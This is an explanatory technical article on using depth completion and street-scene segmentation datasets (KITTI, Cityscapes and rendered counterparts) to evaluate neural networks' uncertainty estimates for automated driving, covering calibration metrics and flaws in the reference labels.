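# Depth Completion and Street-Scene Segmentation as Tests of Uncertainty Estimates for Driving

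## The two tasks, their standard data and the uncertainty in them

Depth completion and semantic segmentation are two standard problems in computer vision. Depth completion means predicting a distance for every pixel of a camera image, using the image and scattered distance measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner). Semantic segmentation means assigning every pixel to one of a fixed list of classes, such as road, car or person. Automated driving software needs both. The strongest methods for both are deep neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that engineers fit to labelled examples.

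These networks make mistakes, and a wrong distance map looks much like a right one. Researchers therefore also use the two tasks to test predictive uncertainty, which is a network's own estimate of how wrong its output may be at each pixel. A good estimate would let a car slow down or rely on another sensor where the output is likely to be wrong. Uncertainty is hard to estimate in scenes unlike the training data, where errors are most likely and ordinary networks often give no warning.

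### One street, two outputs

Suppose a car drives down a residential street. Another car is parked 15 metres ahead, a cyclist is riding 30 metres ahead, there is a puddle on the road, and a row of houses stands at the far end.

In depth completion, the network receives an image of h × w pixels with three colour values each, and a sparse depth map of the same height and width (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019, *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*). A pixel of the sparse map holds a distance if a laser beam landed there and zero otherwise. The network outputs a full h × w depth map. In a street scene, for example, the map might show about 15 metres all over a parked car, 30 metres over a cyclist, and steadily increasing values along the road.

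Most of that map is informed guesswork. The lidar used for KITTI, the best-known dataset for the task, has 64 beams spread over 26.8 degrees vertically, according to Geiger, Lenz and Stiller, who recorded it. If the beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring ones would hit the cyclist about 22 centimetres apart, so seven or eight lines of points would cover the whole figure. Between those lines, the network has only the photograph from which to estimate depth. Lidar data has no points at all for puddles, the sky and very distant objects, as Schilling (2020) points out in *Mind the Gap*.

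The zeros are also a problem because they mark missing measurements, not distances. Uhrig, Schneider and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* that ordinary convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, handle such input badly, even with an extra map marking the valid pixels. They proposed a filter that sums over only the measured pixels and divides by their number.

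For semantic segmentation, the network usually receives only the photograph. The output has the same height and width, but each pixel holds a class. The parked car's pixels should be labelled "car", the puddle's "road", and the cyclist's either "rider" or "bicycle".

The two tasks complement each other as tests because a method for estimating uncertainty might suit only one of them. Depth completion is a regression problem, so the answer is a number that can be slightly or wildly wrong. Segmentation is a classification problem, in which each pixel is right or wrong and the network can divide its confidence among alternatives. Both tasks need an answer for every pixel, use recordings from a moving car and require large networks. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse and Dense Data with CNNs*, switched one design from depth completion to segmentation by changing only its last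 layer.

### Two real datasets and two rendered ones

Gustafsson and colleagues built their comparison of uncertainty methods on four datasets. The table gives their contents and the portions that the study used.

| Dataset | Origin | Label per pixel | Size | Portion used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI depth completion | Real drives in Karlsruhe | Distance, for some pixels | More than 80,000 images | 1,000 selected validation images |
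| Virtual KITTI | Rendered copies of five KITTI videos | Distance | 2,126 frames in 10 versions each | 18,930 training images |
| Cityscapes | Real drives in 50 cities | One of 19 classes | 5,000 finely annotated images | 500 validation images |
| Synscapes | Rendered streets | One of the same 19 classes | 25,000 images | 2,975 training and 500 validation images |

KITTI's *Depth Completion Evaluation* lists over 93,000 depth maps, though counts vary slightly with what people include. Eldesokey, Felsberg and Khan (2018), in *Confidence Propagation through CNNs for Guided Sparse Depth Regression*, count 86,000 training images, 7,000 validation images and 1,000 test images whose reference depths KITTI withholds. Researchers usually analyse results on the 1,000 selected validation images, where the reference depths are public. About 4% of input pixels have a lidar value, which is fewer than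 19,000 of the some 466,000 pixels in an image of roughly 1,242 by 375. The reference maps merge 11 successive scans but still have no value at most pixels.

Cityscapes took far more human labour. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, report that annotating and checking one fine image took over an hour and a half. They divided the 5,000 fine images by city into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and added 20,000 images with coarser labels. Annotators used 30 classes, but 11 of them, including caravan, trailer and guard rail, do not count in the evaluation. A network trained on the remaining 19 has no correct class to assign to a caravan at the kerb. Researchers call an object out-of-distribution when its class is absent from the training labels.

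Both real datasets were recorded in fair weather. KITTI's drives took place mostly in sunshine, and Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. Good scores on either dataset are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work on a winter night.

Rendering lets researchers change the weather in a scene while keeping everything else fixed. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, rebuilt five KITTI videos in a game engine, with the cars and camera in their original positions. They then re-rendered each video with fog, heavy rain, different lighting and a turned camera. The engine already has the distance and object for each pixel, so it can produce exact labels without extra work. Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, re-rendered the same five scenes with better graphics. The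 survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists much larger collections, including SHIFT, a 2022 dataset with about 2.5 million labelled images.

Virtual KITTI has no lidar data, so Gustafsson and colleagues imitated it by keeping a random 5% of the rendered distances and discarding any beyond 80 metres. This matches the density of KITTI's lidar data quite well but not its pattern, because random points do not fall into lines with empty bands between them.

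Synscapes (Wrenninge and Unger, 2018) is the rendered counterpart of Cityscapes. Each of its 25,000 images shows a separately generated street, rendered with path tracing, the light simulation that film studios use. The dataset uses all 19 Cityscapes classes, so a network trained on either can be tested on the other without relabelling.

### How researchers score accuracy

For depth the usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. Over N pixels with a reference distance y and a prediction ŷ,

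RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (ŷ − y)² ).

RMSE squares each error, so large errors get most of the weight. If 99 pixels are off by 10 centimetres and one is off by 10 metres, the average error is about 20 centimetres but the RMSE is about a metre. In late November 2026 the top entry on KITTI's leaderboard had an RMSE of 676 millimetres and an average absolute error of 194, so a minority of pixels with large errors dominates the score. Jaritz and colleagues' 2018 network has an RMSE of 918 millimetres there. The leaderboard uses four measures of accuracy and doesn't measure uncertainty.

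For segmentation the score is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, researchers count the pixels that the network labels correctly (TP), those it wrongly gives to the class (FP) and those of the class it misses (FN), over the whole test set:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

The mIoU averages this over the 19 classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one and the easy road surface doesn't dominate the score. When Wrenninge and Unger trained a network of the widely used DeepLab family on Cityscapes, its IoU was 98% on road and 59% on motorcycles, and its mIoU was 76.6%. The same design trained only on Synscapes scored 50.4% on the same real images. The drop comes from domain shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the data the network is used on.

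### Noise in the scene and gaps in the training

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularised a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty in image tasks like these. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and more data could reduce it.

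The edge of the cyclist's shoulder is an example of aleatoric uncertainty in depth completion. One lidar line hits the shoulder at 30 metres, the next line up passes over it and hits a house at 45 metres, and the edge lies somewhere between the two lines. The photograph helps locate the edge, but it may not be enough where a grey jacket meets a grey wall. More training images would not reduce this uncertainty, because they add no laser beams to the scan. A denser lidar would, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for this input. Distant surfaces are also uncertain, because few beams reach them and each pixel covers a wide area. Kendall and Gal, whose networks estimated depth from images alone, found high aleatoric uncertainty at large distances, on reflective surfaces and along the edges where one object hides another.

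In segmentation, the ambiguity is mostly at class borders. A pixel on the kerb may mix light from road and pavement, and leaves in front of a house mix tree and wall. The labelling policy in the Cityscapes *Dataset Overview* gives the whole region the class of the foreground object, so the wall visible between the leaves is also labelled tree. Annotators still disagree on some pixels. When Cordts and colleagues had different annotators label 30 images twice, the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels.

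Fog that never appeared in training is the standard example of epistemic uncertainty. Cabon and colleagues tested a network that estimates depth from images alone, trained on real KITTI data, on their rendered scenes. In one scene, fog raised the RMSE by 65% over the clear rendered version. In another, the error on the clear rendering was already more than double the error on the real video, and fog added only a little. A rendered test can thus mix the effect of weather with the effect of rendering.

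Fog causes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Training on foggy images would reduce the epistemic part by teaching a network what fog looks like. The aleatoric part would remain, because training could not recover the outline of a pedestrian whom the fog hides completely.

### Gaussian distances and softmax classes

A plain depth network returns one number per pixel and no uncertainty at all. To get an estimate, Gustafsson and colleagues duplicated the network's final layer, so that each pixel receives two numbers: a mean μ and the logarithm of a variance σ². Together they define a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, over possible distances:

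p(y | x, θ) = N( y ; μ(x), σ²(x) ),

where x is the input and θ stands for the network's parameters. A pixel with μ = 30 metres and σ = 0.5 metres has a 95% interval from about 29 to 31 metres.

No dataset contains labels for σ. The network learns it through maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training labels as probable as possible. For one pixel, leaving out a constant, this amounts to minimising

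(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

Suppose the prediction is 2 metres off. With σ = 0.5 the loss is 7.3, because the small variance magnifies the error. With σ = 10 the loss is 2.3, because the logarithm penalises a needlessly large σ. The loss is lowest, at 1.2, when σ = 2, the size of the error. Over many examples, the predicted variance settles near the typical squared error on similar inputs, and Kendall and Gal stress that ordinary depth labels are enough to teach it. They also found that predicting the variance adds almost no computing time.

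A single Gaussian describes depth poorly at object edges. On the cyclist's shoulder the true depth is either 30 or 45 metres, and the Gaussian can cover both only if its mean lies between them, where there is no object.

Segmentation networks have a built-in equivalent. For each pixel the network produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores f into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_k), summing over all classes k.

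Softmax converts scores of 4 for road, 3 for pavement and 0 for car into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. Maximum likelihood training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. If similar training pixels have different labels, the network learns to split the probability between those classes, which is how softmax expresses aleatoric uncertainty.

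### Why training leaves confidence unchecked elsewhere

Both losses are sums over training examples, so neither requires σ to grow or the class probabilities to even out on inputs outside the training set.

Gustafsson and colleagues show the effect on a toy problem. They drew 1,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with x between −3 and 3, and fitted a small Gaussian network by maximum likelihood. The network's predicted mean and variance closely matched the true curve and noise within that range, but its predictions were far too confident outside it.

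Many classifiers use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, so the network is made up of linear pieces. If an input is scaled up without limit, the network eventually becomes a single linear function of it, as *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains. The gaps between class scores then grow in proportion. Multiplying the scores 4, 3 and 0 by five raises the probability of road from 72% to more than 99%, although the input has only moved further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up an input almost always raises a ReLU classifier's confidence in this way.

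The problem is milder for photographs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixel values have a maximum, so confidence cannot increase without limit. Fog also does not scale the image of a clear street by an enormous factor. The theorem explains why softmax confidence carries no guarantee on unfamiliar input, but experiments are needed to measure how serious the problem is on real roads.

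Many different parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, but maximum likelihood keeps only one of them. The usual remedy is Bayesian inference, which averages the predictions of all plausible settings, weighted by their probability given the data. On the toy problem, a computationally intensive approximation of that average gave sensibly wide predictions beyond the training range. For large networks, researchers use sampling methods that need less computation, chiefly ensembles (several networks trained from different random starts) and MC dropout (one network run repeatedly with random units switched off).

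With several sets of predictions in hand, the two uncertainties become separate quantities. For depth, the total variance is approximately the average of the predicted σ² plus the variance of the predicted means. If one network gives 28 metres and another 32, each with σ = 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5. For classes the common formula, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) restates, uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

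entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information.

If two networks both classify a kerb pixel as 50% road and 50% pavement, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 100% to road and the other gives 100% to pavement, the average is still 50% each and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic because the networks disagree.

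Kendall and Gal tested whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty behave as defined. They trained a depth network on a quarter, a half and all of a small dataset. The epistemic variance fell from 7.7 to 4.4 to 2.8, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. On indoor photographs from another dataset, the fully trained network's epistemic variance rose to 4.9 and its aleatoric variance barely changed. They concluded that only epistemic uncertainty grows on unfamiliar data.

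Their own segmentation figures fit that conclusion less well. When a network trained on street scenes was tested on the indoor photographs, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled. Indoor scenes may simply be more ambiguous, but a later paper on recognising facial expressions, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), also notes that both parts increase when images are corrupted. *An Isotropic Approach* criticises the entropy formula, reporting that mutual information is not at its largest under complete ignorance, and that current estimators do little better than chance once aleatoric uncertainty is more than trivial. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends replacing the split with measures derived from the decision at hand.

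Total uncertainty probably matters most for a vehicle, because the cause of the uncertainty doesn't change whether the car should brake. Splitting it by cause still helps engineers decide whether to collect more data or buy a better sensor.

### What a moving car needs from the estimate

An uncertainty estimate that works only on streets like those in the training data is of little use, because nobody can collect every combination of town, season and weather in advance. For this reason, Gustafsson and colleagues train every network on rendered scenes and test it on real ones.

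The uncertainty estimate must also reflect the network's own errors in two separate ways. Pixels with higher uncertainty should have larger errors, a ranking that researchers score with AUSE. The stated confidence should also match how often the network is right, which they score with AUCE for depth and ECE for classes. According to Kendall and Gal, an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky in a fatal crash in May 2016. They argue that high uncertainty on those pixels might have allowed a better decision.

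Uncertainty estimates must also be fast enough to use while driving. KITTI's lidar completes ten turns a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per scan. In 2017, Kendall and Gal's network needed 150 milliseconds for one modest-sized image on a high-end graphics card, and 50 rounds of MC dropout often made it about 50 times slower, or about 7.5 seconds per image. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 100 metres in that time. Hardware has improved since, but the computation needed for ensembles and MC dropout still grows in proportion to the number of runs.

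## How uncertainty is scored, and what the reference labels allow

No dataset records how uncertain a network should be at a given pixel, so researchers take millions of pixels that have a reference depth or class and check whether the network's errors follow the pattern its uncertainty estimates predicted. Most careful studies report at least two scores, because estimates can rank pixels correctly from safest to riskiest and still be far too small everywhere, while estimates that are right on average can be useless for finding the pixels where the network is wrong.

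### Ranking the pixels: AUSE

AUSE, the area under the sparsification error curve, depends only on the order. Gustafsson and colleagues took it from research on optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. For depth, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Sort all pixels in the evaluation set by predicted uncertainty.
2. Remove the most uncertain few per cent and compute the RMSE of the rest. Keep removing more. If the uncertainty is informative, the RMSE falls quickly, because the worst pixels go first.
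3. Repeat with the pixels sorted by their actual error. No other order gives a lower curve, so researchers call it the oracle.
4. Subtract the oracle curve from the first curve and take the area under the difference.

For example, suppose a network's depth errors at four pixels are 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 3 metres, and its predicted σ is always a quarter of the error, or 0.025, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.75 metres. The table compares this network with one that has the last two values of σ swapped.

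| Pixels left | RMSE, oracle order | RMSE, σ a quarter of the error | RMSE, last two σ swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.59 m | 1.59 m | 1.59 m |
| 3 | 0.59 m | 0.59 m | 1.74 m |
| 2 | 0.16 m | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |

In the original case the ranking is perfect, so the two curves coincide and the area between them (AUSE) is 0. After the swap, the pixel with the 1-metre error is removed first and the RMSE of the remaining pixels rises. AUSE is then about 0.29 metres.

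Segmentation has no RMSE, so Gustafsson and colleagues sort pixels by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities and measure error with the Brier score. This is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the ideal one, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A prediction of 72% road, 27% pavement and 1% car has a Brier score of 0.15 if the pixel is road and 1.05 if it is pavement.

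### Checking the size: AUCE

The network in the example has a perfect AUSE, but its σ is much too small. If its errors followed the predicted Gaussians, an error of four σ or more would occur in about one pixel in 16,000, but here every pixel has one. Gustafsson and colleagues point out this weakness of AUSE and add a second score, AUCE, the area under the calibration error curve, to address it.

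AUCE tests intervals. For any confidence level p between 0 and 1, the predicted Gaussian gives the interval

μ ± Φ⁻¹((p+1)/2) · σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The factor in front of σ is simply the number of standard deviations needed on each side to enclose a share p of the probability: 0.67 for p = 50%, 1.96 for p = 95%. Across all pixels, researchers count the share p̂ of intervals that contain the reference depth. If the network is calibrated, 95% of its 95% intervals do. Gustafsson and colleagues compute the gap |p − p̂| at 100 values of p and take the area under the resulting curve.

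In the four-pixel example, an interval covers the truth only if it reaches four σ, which requires p above 99.99%. At lower levels p̂ is 0, so the gap equals p and the area is about 0.5, the worst value AUCE can take.

Multiplying every σ by four would leave AUSE at 0 and lower AUCE only to about 0.28, because every error would then be exactly one σ. With truly Gaussian errors, about a third would be larger than σ and many would be much smaller. So AUCE also depends on whether a Gaussian is the right shape for the errors.

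Conversely, a network that assigns the same σ to every pixel, chosen to match the overall spread of its errors, can have an AUCE near 0 without indicating which pixels have large errors.

AUCE also pools all pixels, so calibration errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 90% of the pixels are road and 10% are cars, and the 90% intervals cover 95% of the road pixels but only 45% of the car pixels. Overall coverage is then exactly 90%, so the gap at that level is zero.

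### How 1% of pixels can vanish from ECE

For classes, the standard calibration score is ECE, the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the pixels into bins by the confidence of the chosen class, for example ten bins from 0 to 1. In each bin they compare average confidence with accuracy, the share of pixels that the network classified correctly. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of pixels n in each bin out of N in total:

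ECE = Σ (n / N) · | accuracy − confidence |, summing over the bins.

Weighting by share of pixels is a problem in street scenes. Suppose 99% of pixels are road, buildings and sky, with confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.99. The other 1% are pedestrians, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy only 0.3. The first group adds nothing to the ECE, and the pedestrians add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The total of 0.005 looks excellent, although the network is 80% confident on pedestrian pixels and wrong on 70% of them.

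*On the calibration of underrepresented classes in LiDAR-based semantic segmentation* (2022) warns that ECE makes networks look better than they are on rare classes. *DA-Cal* (2026) computes ECE for each class and averages the results. If pedestrians had an ECE of 0.5 and the other 18 of 19 classes were perfectly calibrated, the average would be 0.5 / 19, or about 0.026. That is five times the pooled figure but still looks small, so the per-class values are worth reading individually.

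Other variations in how papers compute ECE make published values hard to compare, so an ECE of 0.02 in one paper and 0.03 in another may be little evidence that the first network is better calibrated. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) computes ECE for each image before averaging, which stops overconfidence in one image from cancelling underconfidence in another. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compares bins of equal width with bins that hold equal numbers of pixels. It also uses a random sample of 20,000 pixels per image, because the scores stabilized from about 10,000 in its tests. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so sampling saves a lot of computation, but a small pedestrian may contribute only a few pixels to the sample.

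### Scores for flagging errors and unknown objects

A vehicle may not need calibrated uncertainty if it only has to flag pixels where the network is wrong or that show an out-of-distribution object. The scores in the table measure how well an uncertainty estimate flags such pixels, and the third column gives the value a random estimate would get. Public challenges with unknown objects rank entries largely by scores of this kind.

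| Score | What it measures | Random estimate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a pixel that deserves a flag has higher uncertainty than one that doesn't | 0.5 | 1 |
| False positives at 95% true positives | Share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the target pixels | 95% | 0% |
| AUPR-Error | Share of flagged pixels that are really wrong, averaged as the threshold drops until it catches every error | The network's error rate | 1 |
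| p(accurate \| certain) | Among image patches marked certain, the share that are accurate | Overall accuracy | 1 |
| p(uncertain \| inaccurate) | Among inaccurate patches, the share marked uncertain | Share of all patches marked uncertain | 1 |
| Risk-coverage curve | Average error on what remains as the system discards the most uncertain outputs | Flat line | Same as the oracle |

When the target is rare, a method can have a high AUROC even if most of the pixels it flags are false positives. Suppose an unknown object covers 2,000 pixels of a Cityscapes image, and a method has a 5% false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its AUROC could well be 0.98 or higher. At that threshold it flags 1,900 pixels of the object and about 100,000 pixels of ordinary street, so fewer than 2% of the flagged pixels belong to the object. AUPR reflects this problem because it is based partly on precision,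 the fraction of flagged pixels that belong to the object.

Mukhoti and Gal proposed the two conditional probabilities, p(accurate | certain) and p(uncertain | inaccurate), which are computed on patches and need one threshold for "accurate" and another for "uncertain". A network that marks everything uncertain gets a perfect p(uncertain | inaccurate), so neither value means much alone. The risk-coverage curve is closely related to AUSE. Subtracting the area under the oracle's curve from the area under the network's curve gives the excess area (E-AURC), and lower is better.

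These scores can disagree, even for one network. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) present a software library with 26 of them. They trained a segmentation network on the driving dataset MUAD and tracked when each score was best. The library saves a separate copy of the network for each score, because the best version by one score may be poor by another. This makes it easy to overstate a method's quality by reporting only its best score.

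### From pixels to one number per image

Some decisions concern the whole image, such as whether to hand control back to the driver or save the frame for later inspection. They need a single uncertainty score, usually the average over all pixels.

Averaging uncertainty over all the pixels in an image can hide small objects. If uncertainty is 0.9 on an unknown object of 10,000 pixels and 0.05 everywhere else, the average over two million pixels is about 0.054. An ordinary image with a uniform uncertainty of 0.06 would have a higher average.

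Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, tested the alternatives. These include:

- taking the highest average over any small patch of the image;
- averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold, or only the most uncertain few per cent;
- averaging within each predicted class first, and then over classes;
- measuring the spatial pattern, for instance how much of the uncertainty lies along edges.

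Averaging only the pixels above a threshold can lower an image's score when its uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.5, an image with one pixel at 0.9 and the rest below the threshold scores 0.9. If another pixel rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the score drops to 0.75. If the score is instead the average of the most uncertain few per cent of pixels, cropping away low-uncertainty background changes it.

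Guarino and colleagues ran ten tests in which each method had to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using uncertainty maps from MC dropout. In six of the ten, simply averaging the map did about as well as guessing. Averaging by class did better, as did a method that models how several image scores are distributed on familiar images and flags images whose scores don't fit. No method was best in every case, but the best one for finding badly segmented images averaged the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the predicted segmentation had in the foreground.

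Only one of the ten tests concerned driving, and it favoured the plain average. It used rendered streets from the video game GTA as training data and Cityscapes as the unfamiliar set. Uncertainty was higher overall on the real images, so the average separated the two sets well. The edge measure also worked well, because uncertainty on the real images was blurrier and less concentrated along outlines. This is a fairly easy test, as every unfamiliar image differs from the training data across its whole area. A single unfamiliar animal on a familiar road is more like the biological images in the study, where a few unusual cells or organisms were the only sign that an image was unfamiliar, and the average often failed.

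### How KITTI's reference depths came about

All of these scores treat the reference labels as correct. For depth completion on KITTI, the labels come from the same type of sensor as the input. Uhrig and colleagues merged 11 successive laser scans and projected the points into the camera image. Merging creates new errors, because anything that moves during the scans appears in several places. The first and last scans are a second apart, and in that time a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres.

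Another error occurs because the lidar and the camera sit in different places on the car. Some laser beams reach background that a foreground object hides from the camera. When those background points are projected into the image, they land on top of the object.

To remove both kinds of error, Uhrig and colleagues computed a second depth map from KITTI's pair of cameras, using disparity, the shift of each point between the left and right images. They kept a laser point only where the two depths roughly agreed, then checked the result against a smaller set of KITTI depth maps that people had cleaned by hand. They measured errors in pixels of disparity and counted a point as an outlier if it was off by at least three pixels and at least 5%.

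| Depth map | Pixels with a value | RMSE | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw scan | 4.0% | 2.62 px | 1.62% |
| 11 merged scans | 30.2% | 5.80 px | 9.07% |
| Merged scans after the camera check | 16.1% | 0.84 px | 0.31% |

The last row describes the published labels. Gustafsson and colleagues put their coverage at roughly 30%, which matches the merged scans before cleaning. More recent papers give lower values, 16% in *Temporal Lidar Depth Completion* (2024) and about 14% in *Large Depth Completion Model from Sparse Observations* (2026). The camera check therefore discards almost half of the merged points.

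The labels are accurate on average but less so on cars, where their mean absolute error is 0.9 pixels, compared with 0.3 elsewhere. With KITTI's cameras, 0.9 pixels corresponds to a little over 20 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and about 2 metres at 30. Uhrig and colleagues don't break the errors down by distance, so a typical car at 30 metres may have a better label than that. Still, the best entry on the KITTI leaderboard has an average error of 194 millimetres, about as large as the label error on a nearby car.

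The cleaning also changes which pixels get a label. Lidar and camera measurements rarely agree on reflective or transparent surfaces, so the cleaning removes most points there. This removes wrong labels, but it also removes labels from many of the pixels where a network is most likely to fail and where its uncertainty matters most.

How the reference depths are cleaned also affects results on other datasets. *Zero-shot Depth Completion via Test-time Alignment with Affine-invariant Depth Prior* (2025) examined the reference depths for nuScenes, another driving dataset, from which automatic detectors had removed moving objects. The detectors had missed some, so moving trucks remained in the reference as if they were part of the scene. Switching to a reference based on hand-drawn boxes around moving objects improved the scores of all the methods compared, with no change to the networks.

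### Depth where no laser beam lands

The published KITTI labels have a large gap at the top of the image, where *GAC-Net* (2025) reports no valid lidar values in roughly the first 100 of the 352 pixel rows in the usual test images. Some studies crop out this area, including *Large Depth Completion Model from Sparse Observations*, which keeps only the bottom 252 rows. Much of the area is sky, but it also contains upper floors, traffic lights, bridges and overhanging branches. *Temporal Lidar Depth Completion* reports that RMSE and average error do not reflect differences between networks in regions with few reference points.

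Jansen, Elazab and Kulkarni (2026) argue in *Extrapolation Matters* that the standard benchmark therefore tests the wrong skill. It tests interpolation between neighbouring laser points, but on a real vehicle the camera often covers areas that the lidar doesn't reach, where the network has to extrapolate.

To test this, they kept only a horizontal band of laser points, in the third quarter of the image from the top. The networks they trained used this band as both input and training signal. They scored depth only outside the band, using the normal KITTI labels. Their own method starts from MoGe, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) that estimates depth from a single photograph. It scales MoGe's output to fit the laser points and refines it with a smaller network. They also tested the released versions of two existing depth completion networks, OMNI-DC and DMD3C, and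 retrained DMD3C on raw laser scans alone.

| Method | RMSE, standard KITTI | RMSE, outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI-DC | 1,224 mm | 3,973 mm |
| DMD3C, released version | 1,329 mm | 11,220 mm |
| DMD3C, retrained | 2,135 mm | 7,314 mm |
| MoGe, scaled to the lidar | 2,831 mm | 3,652 mm |
| Jansen and colleagues | 1,619 mm | 2,978 mm |

The ranking of the networks changes almost completely outside the band. Released DMD3C falls from second best on the standard test to by far the worst, and MoGe with simple rescaling rises from worst to second best.

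The test is limited because Jansen and colleagues designed both it and the winning method, and because the released networks had not trained on KITTI. More importantly, only pixels with a KITTI label count, so the test still covers only places that the full lidar reached, and depth in the empty rows at the top remains unmeasured.

The study scores only depth, not uncertainty, but its results suggest testing whether σ grows sharply outside the band. A good estimate should, because errors there more than double for most methods. Standard KITTI scores cannot test this, since nearly all the labelled pixels have a laser measurement close by.

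### Disagreement and mistakes in Cityscapes

On the 30 Cityscapes images that two annotators both labelled, Cordts and colleagues found that agreement rose from 96% to 98% when they excluded pixels that either annotator had marked "void". Annotators chose void whenever they weren't sure, and void pixels count in neither training nor evaluation. The fine labels cover 97.1% of pixels.

Leaving unclear pixels out of a score like mIoU is reasonable, because they have no right answer to compare with. It is less suitable for scoring uncertainty, because a network should be uncertain about pixels that a trained annotator can't identify, yet it isn't penalized for confidently calling them road. The same applies to pixels from the 11 classes outside the evaluation.

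The labels that do count also contain mistakes. Rottmann and Reese (2022), in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning*, looked for them in regions where a segmentation network disagreed with the label and a second model rated the network's answer as very likely correct. They checked the top 200 candidates from the validation images by hand and, counting only clear cases, found 106 label errors. Some were objects that annotators had overlooked, and others had the wrong class.

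Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a detector to find errors they had deliberately introduced into labels by deleting objects, switching classes and adding invented objects. This detector and the earlier method together found 459 real errors in the 500 validation images, though the researchers don't claim to have found them all. They also released corrected labels.

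Even at 10,000 pixels each, 459 errors would cover less than half a per cent of the validation pixels, so they hardly affect an overall mIoU. They matter more for scores that focus on confident mistakes. If an annotator missed a pedestrian whom the network confidently detected, the evaluation counts those pixels as confident mistakes, just as it would in a dangerous failure.

Not every oversight has this effect. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) found some cars and stretches of road, pavement and sky that annotators had left unlabelled by mistake, and those pixels are excluded from the evaluation.

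### What label errors do to a calibration score

If two annotators make mistakes equally often and independently, the 98% agreement means that each is wrong on about 1% of pixels. Shared mistakes would make the true error rate higher.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated network has a confidence and true accuracy of 0.99. If 1% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy drops to about 0.98, so its ECE is 0.01 instead of 0. That is twice the 0.005 that the badly misjudged pedestrians contributed earlier. A second network with the same true accuracy but a confidence of 0.98 is slightly underconfident, yet its measured ECE is almost 0, so the label errors cause it to rank above the calibrated network.

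Some of this is correctable. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being wrong and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With K classes and a measured accuracy ã, the true accuracy a in a bin is then

a = (ã − ε/(K−1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(K−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and 19 classes, the correction raises a measured accuracy of 0.9801 to 0.99. It uses only the average label error rate in each bin, without identifying which labels are wrong.

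Cityscapes violates this assumption because its label errors gather at class borders and on overlooked objects, and a pavement pixel is far more likely to be mislabelled as road than as sky. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) estimates each annotator's error rates from repeated labels in two-class problems. According to the paper, adjusting a network to agree better with its annotators can also make it less well calibrated against the true labels. Cityscapes has repeated labels for only 30 images, which is probably too few to estimate error rates for rare classes.

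Errors in the reference depths distort depth scores in a similar way. Suppose a network's errors follow a Gaussian with σ = 10 centimetres, as it predicts, and the reference depths have independent errors with the same distribution. The measured errors then have a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. The network's 68% intervals cover only 52% of the reference values, and its AUCE is about 0.11 instead of 0.

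A network trained on the same imperfect labels would learn a larger σ that includes the label noise, and would look calibrated. If the network is instead trained on rendered scenes with exact depths, its σ leaves out that noise, so part of its apparent overconfidence on real roads may come from errors in KITTI's labels.

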